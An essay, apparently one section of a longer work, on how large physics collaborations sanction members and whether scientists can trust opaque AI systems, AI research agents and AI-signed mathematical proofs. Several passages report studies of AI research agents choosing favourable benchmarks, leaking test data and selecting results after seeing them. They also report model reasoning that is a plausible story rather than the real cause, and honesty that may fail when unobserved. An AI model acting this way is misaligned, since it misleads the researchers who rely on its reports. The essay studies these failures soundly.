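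In March 2012 the representatives of OPERA's institutes voted on a motion of no confidence in its leaders. The motion failed, but the spokesperson, Antonio Ereditato, and the physics coordinator, Dario Autiero, resigned soon afterwards. They had presented the result as a puzzle and asked other physicists to examine it, and nobody had accused them of inventing anything. Critics inside OPERA thought they should have spent longer examining it themselves.

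Alessandro Strumia, a theorist at the University of Pisa, lost his position at CERN over a talk he gave at its workshop on gender in September 2018. He argued that physics discriminated against men, and criticised a woman who had got a job he had applied for. CERN suspended him within days, and in March 2019 it decided not to extend his status as a guest professor. He remained a professor at Pisa, where CERN had no say in his employment.

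The largest exclusion was a response to Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, not to anything the physicists had done at work. CERN's member states decided not to renew its cooperation agreement with Russia, which expired on 30 November 2024. Several hundred people at Russian institutes lost their place in CERN's experiments unless they had moved to an institute elsewhere. The Joint Institute for Nuclear Research, an international organisation based near Moscow, kept its separate agreement with CERN.

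Members of the experiments had already argued about author lists for months. Some refused to appear on papers alongside Russian institutes, while others refused to remove colleagues who had done the work. For much of 2022, the large collaborations released new papers without author lists and held off publishing them in journals. They settled the dispute early in 2023 by keeping the physicists' names and replacing the names of Russian and Belarusian institutes with a general description.

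### Bad work, bad conduct and neither

Collaborations use the same few penalties for very different offenses. The LSST Solar System Science Collaboration's *SSSC Code of Conduct*, written for astronomers who use the Rubin Observatory, distinguishes social misconduct, scientific misconduct and violations of its publication policy. LIGO can expel someone for any sufficiently serious violation of its rules, so harassing a student and making up data could both lead to expulsion.

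Only a penalty for bad work bears directly on whether a result is reliable. In the clearest case, the Berkeley laboratory dismissed Victor Ninov after its inquiry concluded that he had invented the element 118 data, which gave anyone who had used his other analyses good reason to check them. The OPERA resignations also concerned the quality of work, but they were weaker evidence because a physicist who announces a surprising result too early may still be very good at measurement.

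Even penalties for bad work need some interpretation. A LIGO group's membership may expire because the group did too little, though the calibration it did finish may be excellent. The APS defines research misconduct as a significant departure from accepted practice that is committed intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. Honest errors don't count as fabrication or falsification.

Strumia's removal was no reason to doubt his calculations in particle theory, but bad conduct can affect results indirectly. If a senior physicist humiliates people who question him, his colleagues will stop pointing out his mistakes. Removing a bully might therefore improve a collaboration's results even if his own work contained no errors. The joint code of LIGO, Virgo and KAGRA protects members who raise concerns and states that deference to authority must not compromise ethical judgement.

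The end of the agreement with Russia is not evidence about the quality of anyone's work. A muon chamber that a Russian group aligned in 2021 was as well aligned after November 2024 as before. Physicists elsewhere were right to keep using the data that Russian members had helped to collect.

An exclusion alone is therefore poor evidence about someone's work. A hiring committee that learns only that a physicist lost his signature right can't tell whether to worry about his data, his behaviour or his nationality. Collaborations that keep the reasons secret make this worse. They could at least tell members who rely on his work whether the case raised any doubts about it, without describing what happened.

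### What sanctions cost

Severe penalties can make people hide their mistakes. Suppose a physicist finds an error in a calibration she delivered last year, and there is a 10 per cent chance that somebody else will find it. If the penalty for concealing it is equivalent to losing five years of good standing, her expected loss from keeping quiet is half a year. A purely self-interested person would then admit the error only if the penalty for doing so was less than half a year. If the chance of discovery was 1 per cent, that penalty would have to be less than three weeks.

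A collaboration that wants to hear about errors should therefore punish admitted ones very lightly or not at all, and save its severe penalties for concealment. The APS similarly treats covering up misconduct as a serious ethical violation in itself. LIGO's wording is less reassuring because it allows expulsion for violations that are wilful "and/or egregious", which could in principle include breaking a rule through extreme carelessness.

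The OPERA collaboration found and announced its own mistake, and about five weeks later its leaders had left their posts. Their critics objected mainly to the announcement of the original result, but a young physicist on another experiment could easily draw the wrong lesson, that it is dangerous to admit a mistake in public.

Sanctions also hurt people who have done nothing wrong. When LIGO lets a group's membership expire, a student who did all her shifts loses the right to sign papers, just as the principal investigator who failed to keep the group's promises does. The same happens when Virgo excludes a group. This gives members a reason to press their team leader to keep the group's promises, but students have little influence over team leaders. The individual physicists at Russian institutes were in a similar position, since few of them could have influenced their government.

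LSST:UK, which coordinates British participation in the Rubin Observatory's sky survey, can remove some members' status without its own formal investigation if their employer or professional society has already sanctioned them for a relevant violation. This saves effort and spares witnesses from testifying twice. But if the original finding was wrong, the collaboration repeats the mistake, and the two penalties look to outsiders like independent confirmation of the violation.

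A board vote doesn't remove this risk. Most of the team leaders who vote on an expulsion can't examine the log files or interview the witnesses, so they depend on whoever did. The accused member's own team leader may also have a vote. The 2026 code requires members to withdraw from decisions where they have a conflict of interest, or to disclose and manage the conflict if they can't withdraw, which should help in LIGO and Virgo. Requiring a two-thirds majority protects members against a narrow or hasty decision, but it can protect a popular member more than an unpopular one facing the same evidence.

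Finally, a collaboration may need the person it wants to punish. Virgo requires a group that leaves voluntarily to give at least 18 months' notice, unless the spokesperson agrees to less, so that others can take over its tasks. An excluded group loses its rights immediately. It must leave its hardware and software behind, but its members take with them any knowledge they haven't written down. If they are the only people who can repair a mirror suspension, they probably know that the other groups will hesitate to expel them.

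Expelling an expert can also make earlier results harder to check. A physicist who finds something odd in an old calibration would normally ask the person who made it, but may get no answer if that person has lost access to the data and is angry with the collaboration. If the expulsion was for fabrication, someone will have to redo the work anyway, but if it was for harassment, the collaboration may have good data that no remaining member fully understands.

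## Whether trust requires a collaborator who can be held responsible

When an expert leaves, a collaboration may have nobody who can explain an old calibration. Koskinen argues that scientists who use AI systems are often in that position from the start. A classifier might sort a million cell images into healthy and diseased, and neither the biologists who use it nor the engineers who built it could explain exactly how it sorted them. Yet most philosophers who write about trust in science hold that somebody must be able to answer for work that others accept without checking.

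### Koskinen's argument

Her argument has four premises:

1. Scientists who work together must trust one another, and not just rely on one another, because they often can't judge their colleagues' work.
2. People can trust only an agent whom they can hold responsible for its actions.
3. Scientists now depend in the same way on AI systems, which are opaque and can't take responsibility for what they do.
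4. No human can take full, informed responsibility for such a system either, because not even its developers can know everything relevant about how it reaches its results.

The accepted account of trust in science therefore doesn't cover science based on AI. Koskinen considers these systems very useful and isn't asking scientists to give them up. The problem arises when scientists treat an opaque system's output as evidence. She has no objection to a system that merely suggests a hypothesis for people to test by other means.

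The problem doesn't arise for ordinary instruments because premise 4 isn't true of them. Few members of ATLAS could explain the electronics that measure luminosity, but some people can, and the rest trust those people to have built the electronics properly. Koskinen compares this to crossing a bridge, where we trust the engineers and not the bridge. A curious physicist could also learn how the electronics work. In 2009 the philosopher Paul Humphreys contrasted this kind of ignorance with essential opacity, where a process is so fast and complex that no human could know everything relevant about it.

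Koskinen illustrates the danger with a small, round, colourful patch that Tom Brown and colleagues designed in 2018. When they put a printed copy in a scene, image classifiers labelled the scene as a toaster, and nobody was entirely sure why. A biologist would notice a cell labelled as a toaster, but Koskinen worries more about mistakes that are harder to spot and about value judgements hidden in the system, such as how to balance missed diseased cells against false alarms. If a person had sorted the cells, colleagues could ask her why she chose that balance.

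Human research can be opaque too. Nobody understands the whole of ATLAS, and Humphreys himself noticed that relying on an opaque simulation resembles working in a group where no one understands the whole process. But somebody in ATLAS understands each part, so a critic with a question about the muon chambers can find the people who aligned them, whereas nobody chose the individual numbers inside a neural network. Still, if Winsberg, Huebner and Kukla are right that nobody can justify the overall balance of risks in some large projects, then human research can also fail to meet the standard that Koskinen applies to AI.

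One way out would be to treat the scientist and the AI system as a single extended agent, with the human answering for both. Koskinen considers three versions of this idea:

- Ronald Giere held that a system of people and instruments, such as the Hubble telescope and its staff, can produce knowledge together, but that only the people in it are agents.
- Orestis Palermos and Duncan Pritchard allow extended agents, provided that the human can notice and respond when something goes wrong.
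- Andy Clark drops that condition, because we don't monitor our own memories either.

Giere's view and that of Palermos and Pritchard both require a human who can tell whether the equipment is working, and nobody can fully do that for an opaque classifier. Clark's view would allow opaque systems, but Koskinen points out that Clark counts a device as part of someone's mind only if that person accepts its output more or less automatically. Scientists who keep testing a classifier don't accept its output that way. A scientist could meet Clark's condition by no longer checking the classifier, but that would hardly make her better able to answer for the results.

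Koskinen's better objection is that science doesn't accept the opaque workings of human minds as evidence either. Historians don't accept a recollection without checking it, and a chemist who dreams of a structure still has to demonstrate it. Scientists justify claims with public reasons that don't depend on how they first thought of the claims. When an opaque classifier produces a claim, there may be no such independent reason for it.

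### Answering for a system one doesn't fully understand

Peters (2024), in *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, denies premise 4. He thinks Koskinen asks too much by requiring people who take responsibility for a system to understand everything relevant about how it works inside. In his view, they need only be able to design, monitor and control it so that it follows accepted procedures and is reliable. Developers can do this with a neural network they don't fully understand.

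He also doubts that the problem is as widespread as premise 3 suggests. Many machine-learning methods, such as regression and decision trees, are transparent and often perform about as well as neural networks on well-structured data.

One of Peters's two examples in defence of the weaker requirement is the parents of a three-year-old, who don't fully understand why he does what he does but are commonly liable if he damages something. The example shows that people can be responsible for something opaque, but not that their responsibility gives others a reason to believe what it tells them. The parents' liability would be no reason to use positions for the muon chambers that the child had supplied.

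The other example is more damaging to Koskinen's argument. She accepts that researchers don't have full access to their own thinking. If taking responsibility for a conclusion required knowing everything that led to it, researchers couldn't take responsibility even for their own conclusions.

Koskinen replied in May 2024 that a scientist must give other scientists everything they need to judge whether the conclusion is valid, including her criteria for individual classifications, but needn't report what went on in her head. Koskinen thinks software that tries to explain an opaque system's output can't provide that information. She also rejected the charge that her argument excuses developers. They are morally, and sometimes legally, responsible for building tools whose workings they can't vouch for.

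In his second reply in *Living with Uncertainty*, Peters (2024) asks what "everything they need" means. He imagines a neuroradiologist who diagnoses Alzheimer's disease from a brain scan. She justifies the diagnosis by citing plaques in a particular region, her training on thousands of scans, and the high accuracy of her earlier diagnoses. Most colleagues would accept that. Peters argues that developers can offer much the same justification for an opaque classifier. Some methods estimate how much each feature of the input affected the result, which can reveal whether, for example, a patient's sex influenced a diagnosis when it shouldn't have. Developers can test such an explanation by masking the features it highlights and checking whether the classifier's performance drops.

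Peters is right that Koskinen's standard is too strict if it means full transparency. But two of the radiologist's three reasons, her training and her accuracy, are evidence of reliability and would count equally for a machine that explained nothing. Only her third reason, the plaques, lets a colleague judge this particular diagnosis. With the classifier, judging a particular diagnosis depends on whether the explanation is faithful to what the system did, and Peters leaves scientists and developers to decide how faithful it must be.

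He also suggests that responsibility and trust come in degrees, which fits collaborations well. A spokesperson who can get questions about the luminosity answered takes some responsibility for it, though less than the people who measured it. Premise 4 concerns full responsibility, which hardly anyone in a large collaboration has for much beyond their own work.

### Reliability as a ground for reliance

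Another group of philosophers thinks scientists can accept results from an opaque system without trusting anyone to understand it. Juan Durán and Nico Formanek proposed in *Grounds for trust* (2018) that scientists may believe a computer simulation if the process that produced the result is reliable, meaning that it consistently gives good results. They named four sources of evidence for this:

- tests of whether the program solves its equations correctly and matches the world
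- checks that the result survives changes in the assumptions
- the record of earlier successes and failures
- the judgement of experts

In *Beyond Transparency*, Durán (2026) applies this approach to algorithms in general. Koskinen agrees that it describes what scientists do, but objects that it does not distinguish trust from reliance or address who is responsible.

Ortmann (2025), in *Of Opaque Oracles*, denies premise 1 for AI systems because he thinks scientists don't need to trust them. His counterexample is AlphaFold2, a neural network from Google DeepMind that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. Nobody can say exactly what it learned in training, but experimenters can determine a protein's shape independently, and organisers of a regular competition have tested such programs on structures not yet published. Ortmann thinks what matters is whether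 somebody has convincingly established the system's reliability for a given purpose, and whether those who did so are trustworthy.

Ortmann therefore keeps some trust, but moves it from the people who understand a system to those who tested it. Physicists do something similar when they check the muon momentum scale against the masses of well-known particles. A colleague can accept the check without following the alignment procedure, but has to believe that someone carried it out honestly.

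The phrase "for a given purpose" matters because a system that is accurate at one task may be unreliable at a related one. At the 2026 Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings, John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, pointed out that it predicted the structures of proteins with novel folds about as accurately as those of other proteins, which is strong evidence that it can go beyond familiar cases. But *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (Mo, 2026) cites an analysis of its successor, AlphaFold3, on 74 structures of a family of cell receptors. The program got the overall shape of the receptors right but often misplaced the molecules that bind to them. A drug designer who assumed that accurate receptor shapes meant accurate binding positions could waste months.

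Philosophers also disagree about whether reliability is enough for knowledge. *The Epistemic Cost of Opacity* argues that opaque AI undermines doctors' knowledge when the stakes are high. By contrast, Zakharova's *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* (2025) argues that AlphaFold's predictions can be scientific knowledge even if no individual understands the principles behind them, as long as the scientific community uses them properly. This resembles Hardwig's suggestion that some results are known only by the community.

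People who aren't AI experts also have to rely on trust when they judge whether a system is reliable. Mussgnug, Leonelli and Vallor, in *Responsible AI for Research*, report an argument by Federica Russo, Eric Schliesser and Jean Wagemans that such people can't verify the technical process directly, so they must ask whether the developers took care and whether institutions rewarded them for it. These questions concern the developers' character and what they have at stake, and a physicist asks the same about a colleague whose field she doesn't know.

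### Systems that choose their own methods

Most of this debate concerns systems with one fixed task, but AI research agents can form hypotheses, choose a method, run the experiment and write the paper. *The Agentification of Scientific Research* (2026), by a physicist, argues that AI's role in science changes qualitatively once it can use researchers' own tools.

Reliability is much harder to establish for an agent that writes papers than for a system that predicts protein shapes. A system that errs in 1 per cent of cases has about a 5 per cent chance of getting through 299 independent cases without a mistake (0.99<sup>299</sup> ≈ 0.05). Evaluators who want to be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below 1 per cent therefore need about 300 cases in a row without an error. They can check protein predictions against decades of experimental results, but to test the agent they would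 have to check 300 whole studies, which would have to be similar enough for an average error rate to be meaningful.

Bruynseels, Asveld and van den Hoven (2025), in *Foundation models for research*, call general-purpose models "epistemically promiscuous" because people ask the same model all sorts of questions. Good performance on one question doesn't guarantee good performance on the next. Lee (2026), in *Critically Engaged Pragmatism*, warns that scientists may make a related mistake with AI tools that evaluate research, since they have a history of taking signs of credibility out of context and using them for unsuitable purposes. For example, an agent's excellent scores on programming tests would be weak evidence that it chooses sensible control groups.

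Mo reports that Luo and colleagues studied two open-source systems that carry out research and write papers, and found four kinds of failure: choosing favourable benchmarks, letting test data leak into training, misusing metrics, and selecting results after seeing them. Readers of the finished paper could easily miss these failures. Luo and colleagues needed the logs and code from the whole process to detect them.

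Suppose an agent analyses data that contain no real effect, using a test with a 5 per cent false positive rate. If it runs 20 independent analyses, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or about 64 per cent. Even if the agent ran every analysis correctly and reported the best one accurately, its paper would mislead readers if it left out the other 19, and testing the agent's individual skills wouldn't reveal the omission.

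Human researchers do this too, and their discarded analyses often go unrecorded. Mo wants software to automatically record everything an agent does, as a technical substitute for the reputations and sanctions that constrain people. Such a record would also help to answer Koskinen. A classifier's trade-off between misses and false alarms is hidden in millions of numbers, but an agent that multiplied an uncertainty by five would normally do so in a line of code that anyone could read and question. Her argument therefore applies more strongly to an opaque classifier than to an agent whose analysis others can rerun.

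It applies least to mathematics. In one project that Mo cites, a neural network found patterns in the properties of knots, which mathematicians turned into theorems and proved. Nobody needed to know how the network had found the patterns. A proof gives everyone the public reasons that Koskinen asks for, whoever or whatever wrote it.

However, someone has to read the logs. Mo gives the example of an agent that tries 10,000 configurations overnight. At a minute each, a scientist would need about four working weeks to look through them. Logs also show what an agent did more clearly than why it did it. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, note that the reasoning a model writes out can be a plausible story for an answer it had already reached. Peters's standard for responsible use includes reasonably faithful explanations, so his reply is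 weaker for agents that give misleading reasons for their choice of method.

His reply also assumes that somebody controls the system. The developers of a general-purpose agent shape its training but don't know what studies people will use it for, while the scientist who uses it knows the study but had no part in the training. Each can answer for some of the result, and if a critic objects, each could easily blame the other. *Puzzles to Paradigms* (2026), a survey of research by people and AI agents together, therefore calls for a clear assignment of responsibility.

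Ortmann's argument can still justify relying on an agent's individual results. A colleague who has rerun the analysis and inspected the discarded attempts has good reason to accept the result, whatever she thinks of the agent in general. But members of a large collaboration can't check most of one another's work this way. Researchers seem to recognise the difference. In *How Researchers Navigate Accountability, Transparency, and Trust When Using AI Tools* (2026), participants limited their use of AI for judging whether literature was relevant and correct, because its confident tone hid how uncertain such judgements are.

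### Whether an AI agent could be responsible

Premise 2 would be no obstacle to trusting AI agents if they could be responsible. Philosophers disagree about how to classify them. In *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, Duede (2022) argues that the principles entitling scientists to rely on deep learning are philosophically new. Koskinen calls opaque systems "quasi-agents" because scientists depend on them as they do on colleagues but can't hold them to account.

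Bruynseels and colleagues consider whether AI agents are tools, parts of a larger organisation, or research partners. They conclude that people should trust only other people and organisations, but that scientists can have "thick reliance" on an AI agent. This means expecting it to give predictable results, follow the field's accepted procedures and reflect the field's values. Bruynseels and colleagues want to keep the word "trust" for humans so that it stays clear who is to blame when something goes wrong.

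Bruynseels and colleagues' own account of organisations suggests an argument against them. An organisation has no feelings and can't take criticism personally, but they think people can still trust it in a limited sense because it can make commitments and change course when others complain. An AI agent can also accept a task, state which procedure it will follow, and correct its analysis when someone finds an error. If an organisation's commitments count even though it has no feelings, it isn't obvious why an AI agent's shouldn't.

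Bruynseels and colleagues answer that the commitments belong to the designers and their organisations, and that AI agents lack free will, intentions and mental states. The claim about mental states is controversial, and they defend it only briefly. The claim about commitments is also doubtful in some cases. For example, if an agent writes that it will not look at the test data until the end, its designers have made no promise about those particular data.

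A more practical objection is that nobody can hold the agent to its promise. A university that promises to maintain a calibration has staff, money and contracts, and will probably still exist in ten years. An agent may keep no memory of the project once its session ends. While running, it can explain and correct its work to some extent, but it doesn't bear the consequences if the work is wrong. Mo concludes that AI may contribute to research but that humans must remain accountable for it.

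Marchal and colleagues, who work at Google and so have an interest in the answer, come closest to saying that trust does not require a collaborator who can be held responsible. They would call an AI agent trustworthy if it is demonstrably competent, gives reasons that others can check and refute, and shows virtues such as honesty and humility in its behavior. If it does so reliably, they argue, it serves the same function as a virtuous human expert, whatever its internal states. Koskinen could reply that this account describes reliance rather than trust.

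The disagreement is partly about words, but an agent's behaviour matters either way. An AI agent whose honesty held up in unfamiliar situations could do work that nobody will check, even if nobody could blame it for a lapse. But Marchal and colleagues describe the honesty of current models as "somewhat limited and brittle", so good behaviour under testing is weak evidence of what these models will do when no one is checking. Even a perfectly honest agent would make mistakes, and a person or an institution would still have to investigate them and correct the paper after the agent had finished.

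## Authorship rules for AI and papers that AI systems have signed

Leading journals refuse to list AI systems as authors. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals and publishers, took this position in February 2023, less than three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Its main reason is that an AI tool can't take responsibility for a paper. It adds that AI tools aren't legal entities, so they can't declare whether they have conflicts of interest or manage copyright and licences.

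The American Mathematical Society's publications committee adopted this statement in *Use of Artificial Intelligence*. EDP Sciences, which publishes *Astronomy & Astrophysics*, also adopted it. *Nature* relies only on the argument that authors are accountable for their work and nobody can effectively hold a language model accountable.

The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) gives a similar reason in *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*. Chatbots can't be responsible for a paper's accuracy, integrity and originality, so the human authors must be. Authors must also tell the journal how they used AI. They report help with writing in the acknowledgements and help with collecting or analysing data in the methods section, where they would also describe an instrument.

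The ICMJE (2026) added a section to its guidance in January. In that section, *Use of AI by Authors* states that journals may sometimes treat undisclosed AI use as misconduct and that authors may not cite AI-generated material as a primary source. COPE had tightened its advice on retractions in 2025. It recommends retracting papers that conceal AI involvement or raise serious concerns about who is accountable for the research, according to Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more*.

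Physicists and mathematicians usually post their papers on arXiv, an open repository, before a journal reviews them. arXiv also tells authors not to list AI tools as authors. In May 2026, Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer science section, clarified that authors face a one-year ban if their submission contains incontrovertible evidence that they didn't check what a language model wrote (quoted in FlowingData, 2026). His examples include invented references and a chatbot's leftover offer to make changes (404 Media).

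Dietterich argues that nobody can trust anything in such a paper. An invented reference may do little harm in itself, but it shows that the authors didn't check it, and the same people were responsible for the parts a reader can't verify.

arXiv makes each author fully responsible for everything in a paper, however they produced it. The APS guidelines are much milder, since they let some authors answer only for a limited contribution. If one ATLAS analyst left an invented reference in a draft, a literal reading of arXiv's rule would bar more than 2,500 people for a year. Moderators would surely look for a more sensible response, but they would then have to decide which of the authors had really been responsible.

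### Reasons that would also exclude people

Some human authors can't meet these requirements either. The table compares an AI system with two kinds of author on papers from large collaborations.

| Requirement | AI system | Author who died before publication | Living member who never opened the draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve the final version | Can produce an approval, but it commits nobody | No | Only if silence counts |
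| Declare conflicts of interest | No, according to COPE | No | Yes |
| Manage copyright | No, according to COPE | No | Yes, but rarely has to |
| Answer for the work | Can explain and correct some of it, but bears no consequences | No | Yes, after studying it |

Even in large groups, the ICMJE requires every named member to approve the manuscript and be able to take public responsibility for it. ALICE requires much less, since its members remain authors unless they withdraw. An AI system could read every draft and report whether it agreed, and many physicists do less than that. The objection to its approval is that nobody is accountable for it.

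Conflicts of interest are a weak reason for a ban on AI authorship because somebody else can declare them. If a company's model signs an impressive paper, readers can see that the company gains, without a form from the model. The ICMJE also wants a separate disclosure form from each member of a large group. The joint Higgs mass paper had 5,154 authors, so this would have meant collecting thousands of forms, and those who had died could not have submitted one.

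Copyright is an even weaker reason. CERN normally holds the copyright in its experiments' papers on behalf of the collaboration, so a typical ATLAS author never manages copyright.

That leaves accountability, which an author who has died can't provide any more than an AI system can. A living member can be held accountable, because a reader can write to her, her team leader can make her look into the matter, and her university can discipline her. The journals therefore exclude AI systems for being unable to answer for a paper, while accepting people who could but often don't.

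*Responsibility is not required for authorship* (2025), in the *Journal of Medical Ethics*, reaches the opposite conclusion from COPE. It accepts that AI systems can't be answerable for papers but denies that authors need to be. This second claim is hard to dispute as a description of long author lists, but a journal that adopted it would still need to tell readers whom to ask about a mistake, perhaps by naming a guarantor, as Habgood-Coote proposes.

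The collaborations' own conditions for authorship don't test for answerability directly. An AI agent that worked only on LIGO for 35 hours a week would have a work contribution of 1.0, five times the minimum, and would easily pass the half-effort test. The formula assumes that the applicant is a person in a group whose principal investigator answers for it.

A strict ban on AI authors can also leave a paper with no eligible author. Suppose a model finds a theorem and writes the proof, and the person who typed in the question can't follow the proof. The model can't be accountable, and the person has contributed almost nothing to the argument. If she signs anyway, the paper satisfies the ban, but its author can't answer readers' questions.

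### Papers that name an AI system

*Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) describes this situation as a break with one of the most important norms in mathematics. Mathematicians expect authors to understand their argument, verify it themselves and take full responsibility for it. Those who make a significant advance also travel to give seminars and answer questions. The paper recommends that AI companies release significant results responsibly, and preferably that they stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders can't use. Its recommendations draw on more than 600 replies to a survey conducted after OpenAI announced, without giving details, that it had many results.

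Alfes, Nikolaus and Thom (2026), in *AI and Mathematical Research*, want mathematicians to rethink authorship and recognition. They also warn that blanket bans on AI could push its use into opaque settings. A ban on AI authors might have a similar effect on a smaller scale, because a researcher who can't name the model as an author may be tempted not to disclose how much it contributed.

Agents4Science, a conference held in 2025, required AI systems to be first authors, with people as co-authors. The AI systems received the most prominent credit, and the human co-authors could still answer questions.

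Hexagon, a repository for mathematics and theoretical computer science, avoids the word "author" in its listings. Each entry lists the person who contributed the work, and may also include whether a human wrote most of the text and how much of it a human understands. This resembles Belle's old rule that members had to state whether they had read a paper before signing it. Hexagon doesn't review papers for correctness, so readers presumably have to trust the contributor's claim that someone understands "all parts".

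The most important exception so far came on 2 December 2026, when the AI company Anthropic posted a five-page paper signed by its model Claude. The paper settles the invariant subspace problem, which mathematicians had worked on for decades. Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026) explains that in a space with finitely many dimensions, every complex linear transformation keeps the points of some line on that line. Such a line is an invariant subspace, which helps mathematicians break a complicated transformation into simpler pieces.

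The problem was whether something similar always holds in an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space, where lengths and angles still make sense. Claude's paper proves that it doesn't by constructing a transformation that leaves no closed subspace in place except the zero point and the whole space.

Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) reports that Anthropic credits an internal Claude model with the paper and a formal version of the proof, and its own researchers with reading the paper, confirming the argument and improving the presentation. By reviewing the text critically, the researchers did some of what the ICMJE asks of authors, but Claude signed the paper. A journal that follows COPE would have to ask for a different signature.

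Several people and organisations have in effect shared an author's duties. Anthropic published the files, so it is the obvious body to correct them, and its reputation would suffer if the proof failed. The mathematician Cătălin Badea didn't discover the construction, but he has explained it step by step in a paper on Hexagon. Under the ICMJE's rules, which forbid citing an AI as an author, a medical statistician who needed the theorem might have to cite Badea instead.

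Anthropic had used a similar arrangement in August, with more outside help. Its *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that Claude raised the share of the Riemann zeta function's zeros proven to satisfy the Riemann hypothesis from 41.6 to 67.2 per cent. Two Anthropic mathematicians validated Claude's paper and wrote a short note for experts. Claude supplied a formal proof, and two outside specialists, Brian Conrey and Dan Goldston, examined the paper.

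A person was more clearly in charge of other results made with AI. In November a mathematician at Anthropic presented his solution to another famous problem as his own work, done with Claude's help, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026). Google DeepMind's AI agents worked under a mathematician's guidance on two number theory papers, which the company posted on the same day as Claude's invariant subspace paper. Someone who has guided the work can usually explain why it took the route it did. Anthropic's researchers could explain the finished argument for the invariant subspace problem, but perhaps not how the model came to it.

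### What a proof checker replaces

Claude's paper needed less trust than most because its proof also exists in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A Lean proof spells out every step, and a small program called the kernel checks that each one follows from fixed rules, regardless of who wrote the proof.

Go Check Yourself rebuilt the formal proof from its source files, which contain 3,753 lines of Lean, and ran it through three separate checkers, all of which accepted it. The audit also confirmed that the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms and had no placeholders for missing steps. Anyone with a suitable computer can repeat the audit, so readers don't need to know much about the people who did it.

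If each of the three checkers wrongly accepted one faulty proof in a thousand, and their errors were independent, all three would accept only one in a billion. The true rate is probably higher, because the checkers apply the same logical rules to the same definitions, and a mistake in either could cause all three to accept the same faulty proof.

Reputation would have been a poor guide here. In 1987 the mathematician Per Enflo published a famous counterexample for Banach spaces, a wider class that includes Hilbert spaces. In 2023 he posted a paper arguing that every such transformation of a Hilbert space does have an invariant subspace, and Charles Neville posted another with the same conclusion that year. Both papers contradict Claude's theorem. Someone who judged only by track record would have believed Enflo, who had worked on the problem for decades, over an unreleased AI model. The formal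 proof shows that Claude's theorem is correct, unless Lean or its library of definitions has a fault.

A proof can even be too long for anybody to read. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem in 11 days. The proof is 13 million lines long, so a mathematician reading one line a second would need about 450 eight-hour days to finish it. But the theorem takes only one line to state, so she can easily check that Claude proved the right statement.

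That check is harder for most theorems. In *A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*, Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor warn that Lean guarantees only that the conclusion follows from the assumptions. A reader still has to check that the formal statement means what she thinks it means.

The theorem for the invariant subspace problem could have been mistakenly stated for Banach spaces in general, and a valid proof might then have shown nothing new. Go Check Yourself therefore traced the definitions and confirmed that the statement concerns Hilbert spaces. It also removed the condition that the subspace must be closed, and Lean correctly rejected the altered version. The theorem is false without that condition, because applying the transformation repeatedly to a single vector and collecting all the finite combinations of the results gives an invariant subspace that needn't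 be closed.

*A Summer with Claude and Relative Arbitrage* (Traytel, 2026) describes how Traytel had Claude formalise a theorem in financial mathematics by his second cousin and two co-authors. The work took three weeks and more than 100,000 lines in the proof assistant Isabelle. Traytel knows little about the field and says he is in no position to discuss the mathematics. He can still be confident that the proof follows from its definitions, so he would need an expert like his cousin only to check the theorem's statement and the definitions behind it, not the whole proof.

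Proof checking also doesn't establish who deserves credit. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. It then corrected its announcement to acknowledge the contribution of Spanish mathematicians, who told RTVE, in *El "juego de ecuaciones" que acercó a matemáticos españoles* (2026), that the method was theirs. A valid formal proof would have been the same without this acknowledgement. The ICMJE makes authors responsible for originality as well as accuracy, and here the company had to take on that duty.

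After the machine check of Claude's invariant subspace proof succeeded, Antipov (2026) wrote in *5 страниц против столетия исследований* that it was now up to the scientific community. Mathematicians will want to understand why the construction works and whether they can use the idea elsewhere. They can take their time, since they are no longer needed to confirm that the theorem is true.

### Why a measurement still needs trust

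A checker can verify a proof because the files contain everything the proof relies on, but a measurement relies on facts about equipment at a particular time, which no program can derive from axioms.

If the Berkeley team had written a formal proof that its decay chains, if real, came from element 118, a proof checker could have accepted every step even though Ninov had invented the chains. Genuine raw data can also be wrong. OPERA's physicists could have formally verified every calculation and still have been wrong about the neutrinos' speed, because their timing system was faulty.

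Computer checks can still remove part of the need for trust in an experiment. In the search for Higgs decays to muons, a program could confirm that the analysts' code calculates the fit correctly. If an AI agent had written the code, colleagues could then rely on the calculation without trusting the agent. They would still depend on someone having correctly recorded the positions of the muon chambers. They would also have to judge whether five was a sensible factor for the extra uncertainty, which no program could decide.

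Repeating a measurement is also much harder than repeating a proof check. ATLAS can't rerun its collisions from 2022 to 2024. Its members can reanalyse the recordings, but a fault in the detector would affect every reanalysis. To test the muon decay independently, physicists need another detector, such as CMS, and they have to trust the people who calibrated it too.

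## Track records and penalties for AI systems

If an AI agent had worked out the positions of the muon chambers, no proof checker could confirm them. The analysts who used them would want to know how well the agent had done similar work before, and whether it had anything to lose by doing this job badly. An AI system can have a track record, sometimes a more precise one than any physicist has, but it is much less clear that it can have anything to lose.

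### Published error rates

Hardly anyone knows how often a given colleague is wrong. For AI models, the testing firm Artificial Analysis publishes an estimate. It asks them factual questions and lets them decline to answer. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced the test with 6,000 questions on 42 topics, and the firm has since revised it. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines a model's "hallucination rate" as

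wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partly correct answers + questions declined)

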